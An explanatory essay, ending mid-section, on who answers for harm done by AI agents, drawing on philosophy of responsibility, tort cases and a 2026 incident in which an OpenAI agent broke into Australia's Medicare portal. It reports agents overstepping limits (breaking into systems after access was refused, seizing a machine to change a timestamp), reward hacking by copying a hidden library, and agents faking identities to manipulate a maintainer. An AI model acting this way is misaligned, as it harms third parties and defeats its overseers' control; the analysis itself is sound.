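# Who is accountable when an AI agent acts on its own: operator intent and its limits

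## What does it mean to say that the operator answers for a tool?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it pursue a goal through many steps, using, for example, a web browser or an email account. The people who set agents to work do not choose each step, and sometimes an agent does harm that nobody asked for. The question of who should answer for that harm is a new form of an old question about tools. The standard answer to the old question is that whoever used the tool answers for what it did.

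If a man swings a hammer and breaks someone's hand, nobody blames the hammer. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on designing AI systems that people can control, says that although a hammer can serve as a weapon, its proper use is driving nails, and the user is responsible for keeping to that use. The maker is responsible only if the hammer is defective, for instance if the head comes loose from the handle and injures somebody.

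A tool's operator is the person or organisation that sets it to work. The operator-intent account holds that a tool has no purposes of its own, and that whatever it does in use, it does for a purpose its operator brought to it. On this account, the tool's effects in use are therefore the operator's act, and other people should judge them as they judge the operator's other acts, by what the operator intended.

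In *Mind the gap*, David Gunkel (2017) calls the view that operators answer for their tools the instrumental theory of technology, and he identifies two reasons its defenders give for never blaming the machine. The first is logical: blaming a machine treats an object under human control as if it were an agent. The second is moral: blaming a machine can shield the person responsible. When a bank clerk blames an error on the computer, for example, people tend to stop looking for someone who should answer for it. The moral reason would still hold if the logical one failed, because a machine with some real agency would be even easier to use as a scapegoat.

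Gunkel thinks the theory covers less than its defenders suppose. He takes from Hegel and Marx a distinction between a tool, which a worker uses, and a machine, which takes the worker's place. A self-driving car is a machine in this sense, because it replaces the driver. In February 2016 the US road-safety regulator told Google that, for the company's planned vehicle, it would interpret "driver" as the self-driving system and not any of the people inside. Someone still sends the car on its journey, but the theory was built for people who also did the steering.

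### The manual and the candle

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes how responsibility is usually divided between a machine's operator and its manufacturer. While the machine works as specified, the operator answers for the consequences of running it, and she signals that she accepts this by putting it into operation. If a construction flaw makes the machine depart from its specification, the manufacturer answers. The manufacturer hands over control through the operating manual, which describes what the device will do in normal operation, and in response to what, so that the operator can use it predictably and by her own decisions. Matthias argues that she becomes responsible because she now has control.

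The manual need not be written down. Matthias gives the example of a candle. Nearly everyone knows how to use one and what it will do. If a man uses a candle properly and burns down his house, he is fully responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode and the man had little or no control over the explosion.

He meant to light a candle, though, not to burn down his house. The intention the account needs is therefore the intention to use the thing. To connect that use to the fire, the account also needs the facts that he decided where the candle stood and knew that a flame can set things alight.

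So the account requires that the operator intended the use, controlled the tool, and could foresee what it would do. These conditions are similar to those that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) finds in most analyses of moral responsibility: a causal connection with some control over the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. The encyclopedia's list has freedom in place of intention, a difference that matters when someone acts under threat but rarely when a company decides whether to run a piece of software.

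Matthias also describes a case in which a condition fails. A NASA technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm obscures the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. The technician intended the drive but had little control over it. Matthias thinks people would not hold him or anyone else responsible, and society would bear the cost through taxes or insurance. One might still ask who decided to drive in a sandstorm. The vehicle in this first version of the case does not learn or decide anything, so the traditional practice of holding operators responsible already left some losses with no one to blame. Matthias builds on this case to argue that learning machines turn such exceptions into a widening gap.

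The practice he described is still the starting point. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, restate it using cars, where the driver answers if the car functions as specified and the manufacturer may be at fault if badly installed brakes fail. They add that the account cannot apply to an autonomous system with no human operator, and imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running years after its owner has died. The account would fail completely in that case, but the case is unusual. Most of the difficulty arises when there is plainly an operator but one or more of the three conditions is in doubt.

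### Why the computer itself is not to blame

The first premise of the account, that a tool has no purposes, is obvious for hammers. It is less obvious for a program that searches for ways to reach a goal. Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), supplies an argument for it. She takes from contemporary action theory five conditions that behaviour must meet before it counts as action, and so as something open to moral evaluation:

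1. There is an agent with an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and other mental states, and one of these is an "intending to act".
2. There is an outward, embodied event: the agent does something.
3. The internal state causes the outward event, which is rationally directed at some state of the world.
4. The outward behaviour has an outward effect.
5. The effect falls on a patient, meaning someone or something that it can help or harm.

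Johnson thinks a computer meets the last four conditions fairly easily. When a computer sends a signal that turns off a life-support machine, a change in its internal states causes an outward event, and that event affects a person. But she argues that computers fail the first condition because they have no mental states, and that even if their internal states counted as mental states, none would be an intention to act.

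Johnson illustrates the missing item, intending, with two men who have the same beliefs and desires about Mary. John picks up a gun and shoots her. Jack has a gun within reach but does nothing. Johnson says that only John has the intending, and she traces it to his freedom to choose. The shooting can therefore be explained by his reasons as well as by the mechanics of the trigger. On her view, what a machine does can be explained only by its mechanics.

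Some writers reply that certain computer systems are non-deterministic, so perhaps they are also free in some sense. Johnson answers that nobody can know whether this resembles human freedom in the morally relevant way. That is a decent reason not to treat computers as moral agents, but it does not prove her conclusion that they can never be moral agents. The operator-intent account needs only the weaker claim that present computers are not moral agents, in the sense that one could hold them morally responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports that most philosophers accept something like this. Some disagree about future computers. Daniel Dennett, for example, suggested that a computer able to reflect on its own beliefs and desires, like the fictional HAL 9000, could be morally responsible.

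### The designer's intentions

Even if the machine can't be blamed, Johnson thinks moral evaluation should cover the designer and the artifact as well as the user. An artifact has no mental states, but she says it has intentionality, meaning that its designer made it ready to turn certain inputs into certain outputs. A search engine delivers results because its designers built it to respond to typed words, although they never specified each result for each query. The user then supplies the input that triggers the response. Every action with an artifact therefore involves the designer, the artifact and the user.

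Johnson's test case is a landmine. Soldiers bury it during a battle, and many years later a child steps on it and dies. Neither the soldiers nor the designers intended to kill that child. Yet their intentions explain why the mine was in that field and why it exploded under a footstep, and Johnson considers it a mistake to describe the explosion as if it had no connection to those intentions. The example also counts against the simplest operator-intent account, which considers only what the user wanted. The soldiers wanted to stop enemy troops, and an inquiry that ended there would miss the people who designed a weapon that goes off under anyone's weight.

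Johnson then considers a smarter artifact, a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) in each one it finds. It learns which technique works best on which kind of computer, until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. Johnson argues that this learning doesn't weaken their connection to the harm, because the program learns in the way its designer programmed it to learn. In her view, their ignorance only means that they "are engaging in risky behavior" and ought to be careful about what they release.

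This seems right about a worm, where the user wants to break into computers and only the technique is a surprise. It is harder to apply when the purpose is innocent. Earlier in the same paper, Johnson describes the core of moral agency in a way that excuses people from consequences they could not foresee. Yet she holds the designer and user of the learning program accountable for starting something whose consequences they cannot foresee. These positions are consistent only if knowing that a system is unpredictable counts as a kind of foresight, so that the fault lies in running the risk. Matthias starts from much the same facts about learning machines but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, because he thinks a person who cannot predict the machine lacks the control that responsibility requires. He does allow, in a footnote, that a manufacturer of self-adjusting elevators might be responsible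 for selling them without a proper warning in the manual.

### Blame, explanation and payment

Part of that disagreement comes from the word "responsible". Matthias says he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together, but the two can fall on different people. A person is morally responsible for an outcome if it is fitting to blame or praise them for it. A person is accountable if they must explain the outcome and face its consequences, whether or not they are to blame. A person is liable if they have a legal duty to compensate someone or undergo punishment.

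Moral responsibility, accountability and liability can fall on different parties, as an invented case shows. A woman hires a van, the brakes fail, and the van goes through a shop window. A mechanic employed by the hire firm had skipped the brake check and signed the form anyway, so he is morally responsible. The firm's safety manager is accountable because she has to explain to the inspectors how the van left the yard and may lose her job over it, even though her procedures were sound and she had no reason to suspect the mechanic. The firm is liable for the window because the law commonly makes employers pay for wrongs that their employees do at work. The woman driving the van was its operator in the plainest sense, but she is not morally responsible, accountable or liable.

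The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia entry summarises, distinguishes liability from accountability a little differently. In her view, liability means finding someone to blame and make pay, after which everyone else is excused, whereas accountability applies to everyone involved. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, shows why she would want the wider notion. Over two years in the 1980s, it gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. Many people had something to explain, because software errors, thin testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part. But the investigators Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner concluded that it was hard to blame any single person.

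### Who is who when an agent runs

A typical AI agent involves more parties than a hired van. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents, and its criteria for inclusion give a workable description of an agent. An agent must work with little human oversight and cope with vague instructions. It must break a high-level objective into smaller goals, which in practice meant being able to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. It must be able to change things in its environment as well as talk to a user. The Index adds that words such as "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computation and imply no human-like intention. That caution applies to any discussion of blame, because these verbs make it sound as if Johnson's first condition had already been met.

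The model alone only produces outputs. The scaffold, the ordinary software around it, passes it information and carries out the actions it selects. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this software a technological "wrapper" and describes the loop in which it works. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. When a customer emails, the scaffold sends the email and the shop's instructions to the model. The model returns a next step, such as looking up the order. The scaffold runs the lookup, adds the result to the earlier information, and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until a reply or a payment goes out. The shop's staff may see none of the intermediate steps.

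The shop is the operator, because it gave the agent its task and its access to the payment system and switched it on. The developer is whoever built or trained the system. That will often be two companies, one that trains the model and another that writes the scaffold and sells the agent, since Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents they surveyed rely on one of three model families, GPT, Claude or Gemini. The customer is neither developer nor operator, though her email started the sequence. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reserves "operators" for those who build on its programming interface and distinguishes them from end users. Someone who runs a finished agent on her own laptop may be only an end user in Anthropic's vocabulary, but for questions of responsibility she is its operator, because she set the agent to work.

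People look to the operator first. According to *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), regulators argue that responsibility should lie with whoever deploys an agent, not the model's vendor, while practitioners doubt that deployers can monitor every agent and its decisions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) observes that people around an agent often treat its owner as responsible without saying so. But in one of its case studies, the agent carried out a request from someone other than the owner, and the paper leaves open whether the owner, the person who triggered the behaviour or the deploying organisation should answer for it.

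The shop in the refund example meets the first condition, since it meant to use the agent for refunds. Control and foresight are less certain. Matthias's operator had a manual describing how the machine would respond, and she took on responsibility with that knowledge. The nearest equivalent for an agent is whatever its developer publishes about its behaviour and safeguards. Staufer and colleagues looked for such information up to the end of 2025. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index, and agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 agents. Business customers may learn more in private, but an operator who relies on public documents will often have accepted responsibility while lacking much of the information that Matthias's operator had.

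## Did accountability for tools ever rest on intent alone?

People were held accountable for harms they did not intend long before anyone built an AI agent, and judges explained why in writing. An operator who did not know what her agent would do can often truthfully say that she never meant it to do harm, but that alone does not settle whether she is accountable.

Most of this writing concerns liability rather than blame. Still, the cases show at least four grounds for holding a person accountable for harm: she intended it, she was careless, she kept something dangerous, or somebody was acting for her. These grounds serve different purposes. Some are mainly about desert, or treating people as their conduct merits, while others do more to deter future harm or compensate the victim.

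### Using a tool to injure

A spring gun is a firearm that a landowner rigs to go off when somebody disturbs it. In *Railroad Company v. Stout* (1873), the U.S. Supreme Court cited *Bird v. Holbrook*, an older English case in which a landowner was liable to a trespasser injured by spring guns on his land.

The owner of a spring gun doesn't pull the trigger or know whom it will hit, but he has still used a tool to injure, because spring guns are meant to shoot intruders. To hold him accountable for intentional injury, the victim must show that he meant to cause this sort of injury and that his device caused it. An owner who believed the gun was unloaded lacks that intent, although he may have been careless. Accountability based on intent is mostly about deserved blame, which is clearest when an injury is deliberate, and many crimes require a guilty mind of some kind.

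The same reasoning applies to a person who tells an AI agent to wreck a competitor's website, even if she doesn't know how the agent will do it.

### Leaving a machine unguarded

*Stout* was about a railway turntable, a revolving piece of track for turning engines round. It stood unguarded in the open near a hamlet of 100 to 150 people, and the latch meant to keep it from turning was broken. Henry Stout, aged six, went there with two older boys. They began to turn the table, and when Henry tried to climb on, the moving rail crushed his foot against the fixed one. Nobody at the company had wished him harm or set the turntable moving.

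A jury awarded Henry $7,500, and the U.S. Supreme Court let the award stand. The trial judge had told the jurors that to find for Henry, they had to conclude that the turntable was likely to injure children if left unlocked or unguarded, and that the company had reason to expect children to go there and get hurt. The evidence was not strong, and the Supreme Court called the negligence slight. An employee had seen boys playing on the turntable and told them to stop, but he was not in charge of it and did not report them to anyone who was. The Court also said the company could have prevented the accident cheaply. Railway companies usually fitted a latch or bolt, and the one on this turntable weighed eight or ten pounds, so very small boys would probably not have bothered to lift it.

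Negligence means causing harm by failing to take the care one owed to others. Someone who took reasonable care has a defence, and so does someone who could not have foreseen harm of that kind. The Court gave the example of a coach driver who keeps a suitable distance from a precipice but has an accident because a rein or an axle breaks unexpectedly. The negligence rule compensates victims and gives companies a reason to mend their latches. Liability is also partly deserved, because the careless person fell short, though less badly than the man with the spring gun.

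The railway company only had to foresee that children might play on the turntable and get hurt, not that Henry would do so on that particular afternoon. An operator can rarely predict an agent's exact steps, but she can often predict the kind of trouble it could cause if she lets it delete files or send money. By this standard, not knowing the details is not much of an excuse.

### Keeping something dangerous

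In November 1962, contractors digging a tunnel for New York City set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from Ann Spano's garage in Brooklyn. Spano sued them for wrecking it but did not try to show that they had been careless. Under a rule dating from 1893, she would have lost, because she claimed damage only from the blast itself and not from flying rocks.

In *Spano v. Perini Corp* (1969), the New York Court of Appeals abandoned its earlier rule and held that anyone who blasts is liable without fault for injury to neighbouring property. The judges were deciding who should bear the cost of the damage, and they preferred to put it on the people who had engaged in the dangerous activity rather than on the innocent neighbour. They did not think the contractors had done wrong by blasting.

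This is strict liability, which means liability for harm without proof of intent or carelessness. It still requires proof that the defendant's activity caused the harm. The contractors' expert blamed the garage's condition on poor maintenance, and the judges sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the blast had caused the damage.

Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, a teaching handout, reproduces the strict liability rules in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law on injuries. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. The owner of a wild animal is strictly liable for physical harm it causes. The owner of any other animal is strictly liable only if she knows, or has reason to know, that it has dangerous tendencies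 abnormal for its category and the harm comes from one of them. So a bear's owner is liable for its first bite, but an ordinary dog's owner may not be, unless she was careless or a local statute is stricter.

Strict liability has limits, even for owners of dangerous animals. Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, quotes an example from the previous Restatement in which a man leads a tame bear along a public road. He is liable if it mauls anyone, whatever precautions he took. But if the bear escapes and falls asleep on the road, and a careful driver runs into it on a dark night, the owner is not liable unless he was negligent, because the risk of hitting a bear in the dark is not what makes bears dangerous.

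Simons also explains why the law might use strict liability when negligence already gives people a reason to be careful. One reason is that it deters in a different way. Courts find it hard to judge whether somebody should have kept a bear at all, but strict liability makes the owner consider that question herself, because she will pay for whatever the bear does. Another reason is fairness. Few people keep wild animals, so the bear's owner imposes a risk on her neighbours that they do not impose on her. Most people drive, by contrast, so the risks they impose on one another roughly cancel out.

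If nearly every business ends up running AI agents, the same reasoning would exempt agents from strict liability, as it does cars. Shavell (2024) argues that exempting common activities is a serious mistake, because it leaves all common dangerous activities outside strict liability. Even without that exemption, the Restatement's rules would be hard to apply to most agents, because the rules cover physical harm and most agents handle messages, files and money.

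### Having others act for you

Suppose a furniture shop employs a man to deliver sofas. The shop took every reasonable precaution, including checking his licence, training him well and giving him a sensible schedule. One afternoon he reverses without looking and knocks down a garden wall. The shop will normally have to pay, even though it didn't intend the damage and delivering sofas isn't unusually dangerous, as blasting is. This is vicarious liability, or liability for a wrong done by someone else.

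The owner of the wall must show that the driver committed a wrong, was the shop's employee and was doing the shop's work. If he was driving carefully and the wall fell over by itself, the shop is not liable, because nobody committed a wrong. The shop usually wouldn't have to pay either if he had borrowed the van for a weekend trip.

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) distinguishes vicarious liability from liability for an employer's own failings. A principal, meaning a person for whom an agent acts, may be liable for "negligent hiring" or "negligent supervision". The furniture shop has a good defence to both, but these defences don't help it against vicarious liability, which doesn't depend on the shop having done anything wrong.

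The shop would often not be liable if the driver had run his own delivery business. *Murphy v. City of New York* arose from a dynamite explosion during construction of the New York subway. The dynamite belonged to a subcontractor named Shaler, and the judges treated it as settled that a contractor is not liable for a subcontractor's wrongful act unless the circumstances are exceptional.

The most obvious purpose of vicarious liability is compensation, since a shop is more likely than its driver to have insurance. Another is deterrence, because the shop sets the routes and deadlines and will pay if they make accidents more likely. The shop's liability has little to do with whether it deserves blame, although the driver may deserve some.

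### Is an AI agent more like an animal or an employee?

The law classes a dog as an object even though it acts on its own. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares dogs to AI systems, which can also cause harm but can't bear legal responsibility for it. In both cases, the victim has to find a person or a company to hold responsible.

The animal analogy understates how much control an operator has. Unlike a dog owner, she can give instructions in words, such as to refund only orders under fifty dollars. The agent may not comply, but the instructions are still a means of control, and she can misuse it by making them vague or reckless. A court could read those instructions afterwards.

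*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers adapting Britain's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous species is strictly liable, to agents that escape their users' control. It doubts that this would work well in practice, because an agent may never have behaved dangerously before. Its user would then have no way of knowing that it was dangerous, and would not be liable.

The owner of a bear can't use that excuse, because the law judges bears as a category. These categories come from long experience. In *Rhodes v. MacHugh*, a 2015 case in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*, the judge quoted a comment that the common law generalises that livestock are not excessively dangerous, though courts might one day consider particular sexes of a species separately. Nobody has comparable experience of AI agents. But thousands of operators may run agents on the same model, so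 a serious incident with one agent is a warning about the rest, at least where they have similar scaffolds and permissions. One dog's bite reveals much less about other dogs. An operator whose own agent has a clean record might therefore still have reason to know of the danger, if somebody published the incident.

The employment analogy has an initial advantage because an employee, like an AI agent, can follow instructions in words. Johnson, who had denied that computers could be moral agents, develops a version of this analogy with Powers in *Computers as Surrogate Agents* (2009). They use the term "surrogate agency" for what stockbrokers and lawyers do when they act on behalf of others, with duties that come from that role.

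Johnson and Powers compare computer agents to stockbrokers. A client authorises a stockbroker to take a range of actions towards a result the client wants, gives him information, and expects him to stay within limits. A user does much the same with a computer agent. But a stockbroker often has a duty to find out what he needs to know and keep it up to date, while a computer agent's information depends on its program and its user. A client can also sue a stockbroker who is careless or exceeds his authority. Johnson and Powers conclude that people should develop standards of diligence and authority for computer agents, perhaps before using them.

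The philosopher Fabio Tollon accepts that machines can act for people in this way, but he has reservations about calling them autonomous agents. In engineering, "autonomous" just means working without much human control, while in ethics the word has traditionally supported claims about moral responsibility. An agent that works unsupervised all night is autonomous in the engineering sense, but that doesn't mean anyone can blame it for what it does.

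Nobody can sue the agent, which creates two difficulties for the employment analogy. The first concerns deterrence. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari asked what anyone could do to an entity with no money to lose and no body to imprison. The furniture shop's driver drives carefully partly because he could lose his job or savings. With an AI agent, legal incentives can work only on the people and companies around it.

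The other difficulty is that vicarious liability requires the agent to have committed a wrong. The furniture shop is liable because its driver did. If an AI agent has no legal duties, it can't commit a wrong, so strictly speaking its operator has nothing to be vicariously liable for. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests a way round this based on US agency law, which makes a principal liable for an agent's wrongful conduct if it falls within the agent's actual authority or the principal later approves it. A comparable rule would apply to those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents, with a standard of care that rises with the agent's ability in its field. A court could then ask whether the agent's conduct fell short of what would be expected of a competent person doing the same job. One drawback, acknowledged in the paper, is that a higher standard for specialised agents might lead well-funded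 companies to avoid building them and leave the work to firms whose agents are less safe.

The rule about subcontractors should probably not carry over to AI agents. When the contractor in the subway case escaped liability, the victims could still sue Shaler. An operator who called her AI agent an independent contractor would be shifting liability to something that cannot pay damages. She could more reasonably try to shift it to the developer, who has no counterpart in ordinary employment because human workers are not manufactured. Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency* notes this difference, observing that a company typically builds and manages an AI agent.

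### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Harvard law lecturer Jordi Weinstock, international law professor Jonathan Zittrain, and Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at the university's Berkman Klein Center, have tried to make the animal analogy more useful by distinguishing between kinds of animals. In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock describes their "canine" framework, which classifies an AI system by how dangerous it is and by its "domesticity", meaning its relationship to a responsible party, or how far anyone can control it. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes domesticity as whether a person or organisation can be held accountable.

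| Class | Danger | Accountable owner | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | A city's chatbot that gives businesses wrong legal advice |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | A system that helps rank emergency patients |
| Fox | Low | None clear | An agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who rejected its code |
| Wolf | High | None clear | An agent that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet |

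AI agents as a group do not fit into any one of these classes. Weinstock says that access to money makes an agent much more dangerous, so the online shop's refund agent moves closer to the pit bulls when the shop connects it to the payment system, even though the model hasn't changed. An agent can also lose its owner, and Weinstock says that one still running after everyone has forgotten its task is like a stray dog. He expects some future agents to sit under so many layers of other agents that no one can trace any harm back to a person.

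The framework is more useful for identifying whom to sue than for establishing the grounds for suing them. Someone hurt by a Pomeranian knows whom to sue but may still have to prove carelessness. The word "wolf" can also mislead, because Weinstock's wolf belongs to nobody, while the Restatement's rule on wild animals applies to people who own or possess them.

Domesticity also combines having an owner with being under control, but an agent can have an owner without being under control. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI got onto the internet during a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Harvard Magazine presents this as one version of the wolf scenario. OpenAI had lost control of the agents, but they were clearly OpenAI's, so for someone seeking compensation they were closer to pit bulls than to wolves.

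The same incident supports a more serious objection, that it may be unclear whether an agent belongs to the class until after the harm. Before the test went wrong, those agents had a known owner and were supposed to be contained. If no one can apply the label with confidence until afterwards, operators can't use it to decide what precautions to take.

Weinstock's proposal for digital "collars" partly addresses this. A collar would be standardised data on who owns an agent, what it can do and what it is permitted to do. A bank's website could refuse any agent without one, and a shop could let agents browse but not buy. These rules would apply before any harm occurred, and nobody would have to predict an agent's character. They deal fairly well with doubts about ownership but less well with doubts about danger, because a list of permissions describes the risk only while the agent keeps to them,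 and OpenAI's agents did not. For harm that nobody can trace to an owner, Weinstock suggests industry-funded insurance pools or government-run compensation funds, which would pay the victim without first settling who was at fault.

### When the operator says she did not mean it

Suppose the shop's refund agent wrongly tells a bank that a customer is a fraudster, and the bank freezes her account. The shop wanted the agent to handle refunds and never asked it to report customers. If she accuses the shop of trying to hurt her, its lack of intent fully rebuts that accusation.

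She could instead say that the shop was careless. That claim would depend on whether the shop should have expected false accusations from an agent that could email outsiders without anyone checking, and on what a check would have cost. Or she could say that the agent was doing the shop's work with the shop's authority, so the shop should answer for it as it would for a clerk who sent the same email. A claim that the agent was a dangerous thing to keep would probably fail under the Restatement's rules because the harm was not physical. The shop may have good answers to all three claims, but they will have to rest on something other than its innocent intentions.

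## How does an AI agent come to do what its operator did not intend?

Nobody at the shop told its refund agent to email a bank. Following one refund through the agent's loop shows how the email could still go out.

The shop supplies a goal, such as dealing with refund requests quickly and fairly, and some permissions: the agent may look up orders, make payments and send email. A customer writes that her lamp never arrived. The model's first plan is to check the order, check the delivery, then pay. The first tool call looks up the order and shows that the customer has had four other refunds this year. With that in its input, the model produces a new plan that treats her as a possible fraudster. A few rounds later, the plan includes an email to her bank. The scaffold sends it because the shop gave the agent an email account.

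The shop expresses its intent through the goal and permissions it gives the agent. By the second plan, these no longer determine what the agent does, because that plan depends on a refund history that nobody at the shop has looked at. Another run on the same complaint might have ended in an ordinary refund. Permissions are also a crude way to express intent. The shop wanted the agent to email customers, but the email account it provided also lets the agent write to banks.

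In OpenClaw, the open-source scaffold behind the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, the owner's instructions sit in text files that the scaffold adds to the model's input on every turn. However, the agent can edit those files, including its own operating instructions. By default, OpenClaw also starts a turn every thirty minutes, without anyone asking, so that the agent can check whether anything needs attention. In the study, though, people started most of the agents' actions, and the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act alone. Bugs in the scheduling software may explain some of this, but the finding still counts against the idea that agents go astray because they have too much initiative.

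An agent can depart from its operator's intent in at least four ways. The operator may not specify how to do the task, the agent may work around an obstacle, someone else may give it instructions, or another agent may do so. Real incidents often combine these.

### Open instructions and obstacles

Loris Degioanni, founder of the cybersecurity company Sysdig, argues in Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* that much of what people call autonomy is an agent filling gaps that people left. An instruction can seem complete to its author because she takes the missing parts for granted. The shop, for example, never wrote "do not contact banks" because any clerk would have known not to.

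An agent fills gaps in its operator's instructions partly with habits it learned when the developer trained it. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in describes an agent in training that had to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent could check its work by comparing its outputs with those of the hidden library. It found a way to reach the original and copied it. Because the copy matched, the training process rewarded the agent, which reinforced the behaviour. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a model earns its reward in a way the task's designers did not have in mind. OpenAI says the boundary between reward hacking and useful behaviour is hard to draw in training, because people often want an agent to find shortcuts. When an operator later gives such a model a loosely worded task, the model may act on a habit that she neither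 chose nor knows about.

Obstacles widen the gap between what an operator intends and what an agent does, because the method the operator had in mind no longer works. In another training task from the same report, OpenAI told an agent to publish a post on a practice social media site and set the post's update time to a particular date and hour. The site's interface had no way to set the time, so the agent explored the machine it was running on, gained full control of it, and changed the time from there.

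A person with that job would probably have reported that it couldn't be done. *Agents of Chaos* uses an autonomy scale from L0 to L5, on which an L3 agent can recognise that a situation is beyond its competence and hand control to a human. The paper puts its own agents at L2. They could send an email or manage files, but could not reliably tell when to stop and defer to their owners.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had the same problem in its cybersecurity tests. Live Science reports that agents took unsanctioned actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious cases, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, created fake identities and tried to manipulate the human maintainer into accepting its changes. The institute's researchers had not asked for any of these actions. Some tasks were set up incorrectly, which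 made them difficult or impossible to complete as expected, and some agents then looked for ways forward outside the test. This rate is a poor guide to how often refund agents would act this way, because a cybersecurity test asks the agent to look for weaknesses.

An agent can run into both faults, such as a broken link, and refusals, such as a denial of access. A person knows that these call for different responses, but an agent receives both as text in the result of a tool call. If it treats a refusal as another fault to work around, it can end up breaking into a system while carrying out an innocent task.

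### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal with aggregate figures on the country's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked its access to certain information, the agent broke in, between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June UTC).

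The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles, who called the impact relatively minor. Live Science lists three other government websites among the systems the agent accessed, but Marles said those visits appeared to be entirely normal and involved only public information.

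OpenAI was both developer and operator here, so the question of accountability isn't split between two companies. That makes the case a fairly clean test of the operator-intent account's three conditions: intended use, control and foresight.

OpenAI had the agent look up answers and statistics about Australia, but did not intend the break-in. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, the company said that the incident arose during an internal evaluation. Its spokesperson said that "our models took actions we did not intend", and nobody in the Australian government seems to have claimed otherwise. An inquiry that considered only OpenAI's intent would therefore call the episode an accident.

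Control is harder to assess. OpenAI chose the task, gave the agent internet access and ran it without the usual safeguards of its public models, but nobody at the company could have stopped the agent that night, because nobody knew what it was doing. OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August, almost eight weeks afterwards, following a review of what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs. Matthias's technician, steering a vehicle on Mars, had to wait twenty minutes for a signal and could do nothing about the distance. OpenAI could have watched its agents more closely, so its lack of control in June was partly a result of how it had set up the work. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the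 internet in an unexpected way. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports his claim that this allowed the company to tell the state of New South Wales about another case of improper access within 48 hours.

OpenAI could hardly have predicted that this agent would break into this portal, but it had some reason to expect that kind of trouble. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents it couldn't reach, and it tried to compromise an internal service to get online. Five days later, another agent used somebody's exposed Hugging Face login token to look for a missing file. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents gaining internet access that the company had not allowed. All of this happened before the Medicare run. The report is less clear about how much of it anyone understood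 at the time, since OpenAI pieced together much of the story after July. The company's logs gave it the means to foresee such trouble, but only if someone read them. Whether someone should have read them sooner is a question about care, which the company's intentions do not help to answer.

OpenAI emailed the government about the break-in on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened and four weeks after OpenAI's own security team had written it up. Information Age reports that the email went to a public address for cybersecurity tip-offs. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened it about 36 hours later, and the news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after the email was sent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay when he announced the breach on 24 September, though Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health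 portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed it.

OpenAI may have needed some of those four weeks to establish what had happened. But the company, not the agent, had to decide whom to tell, when and through which address, so it can't answer a complaint about those decisions by saying that it did not intend the breach. Kwon told the committee that the company's response had not been good enough. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both said they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches. The government has since promised one.

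### Instructions from somebody else

The Medicare agent was at least working on its operator's task. An agent can also end up working on a stranger's.

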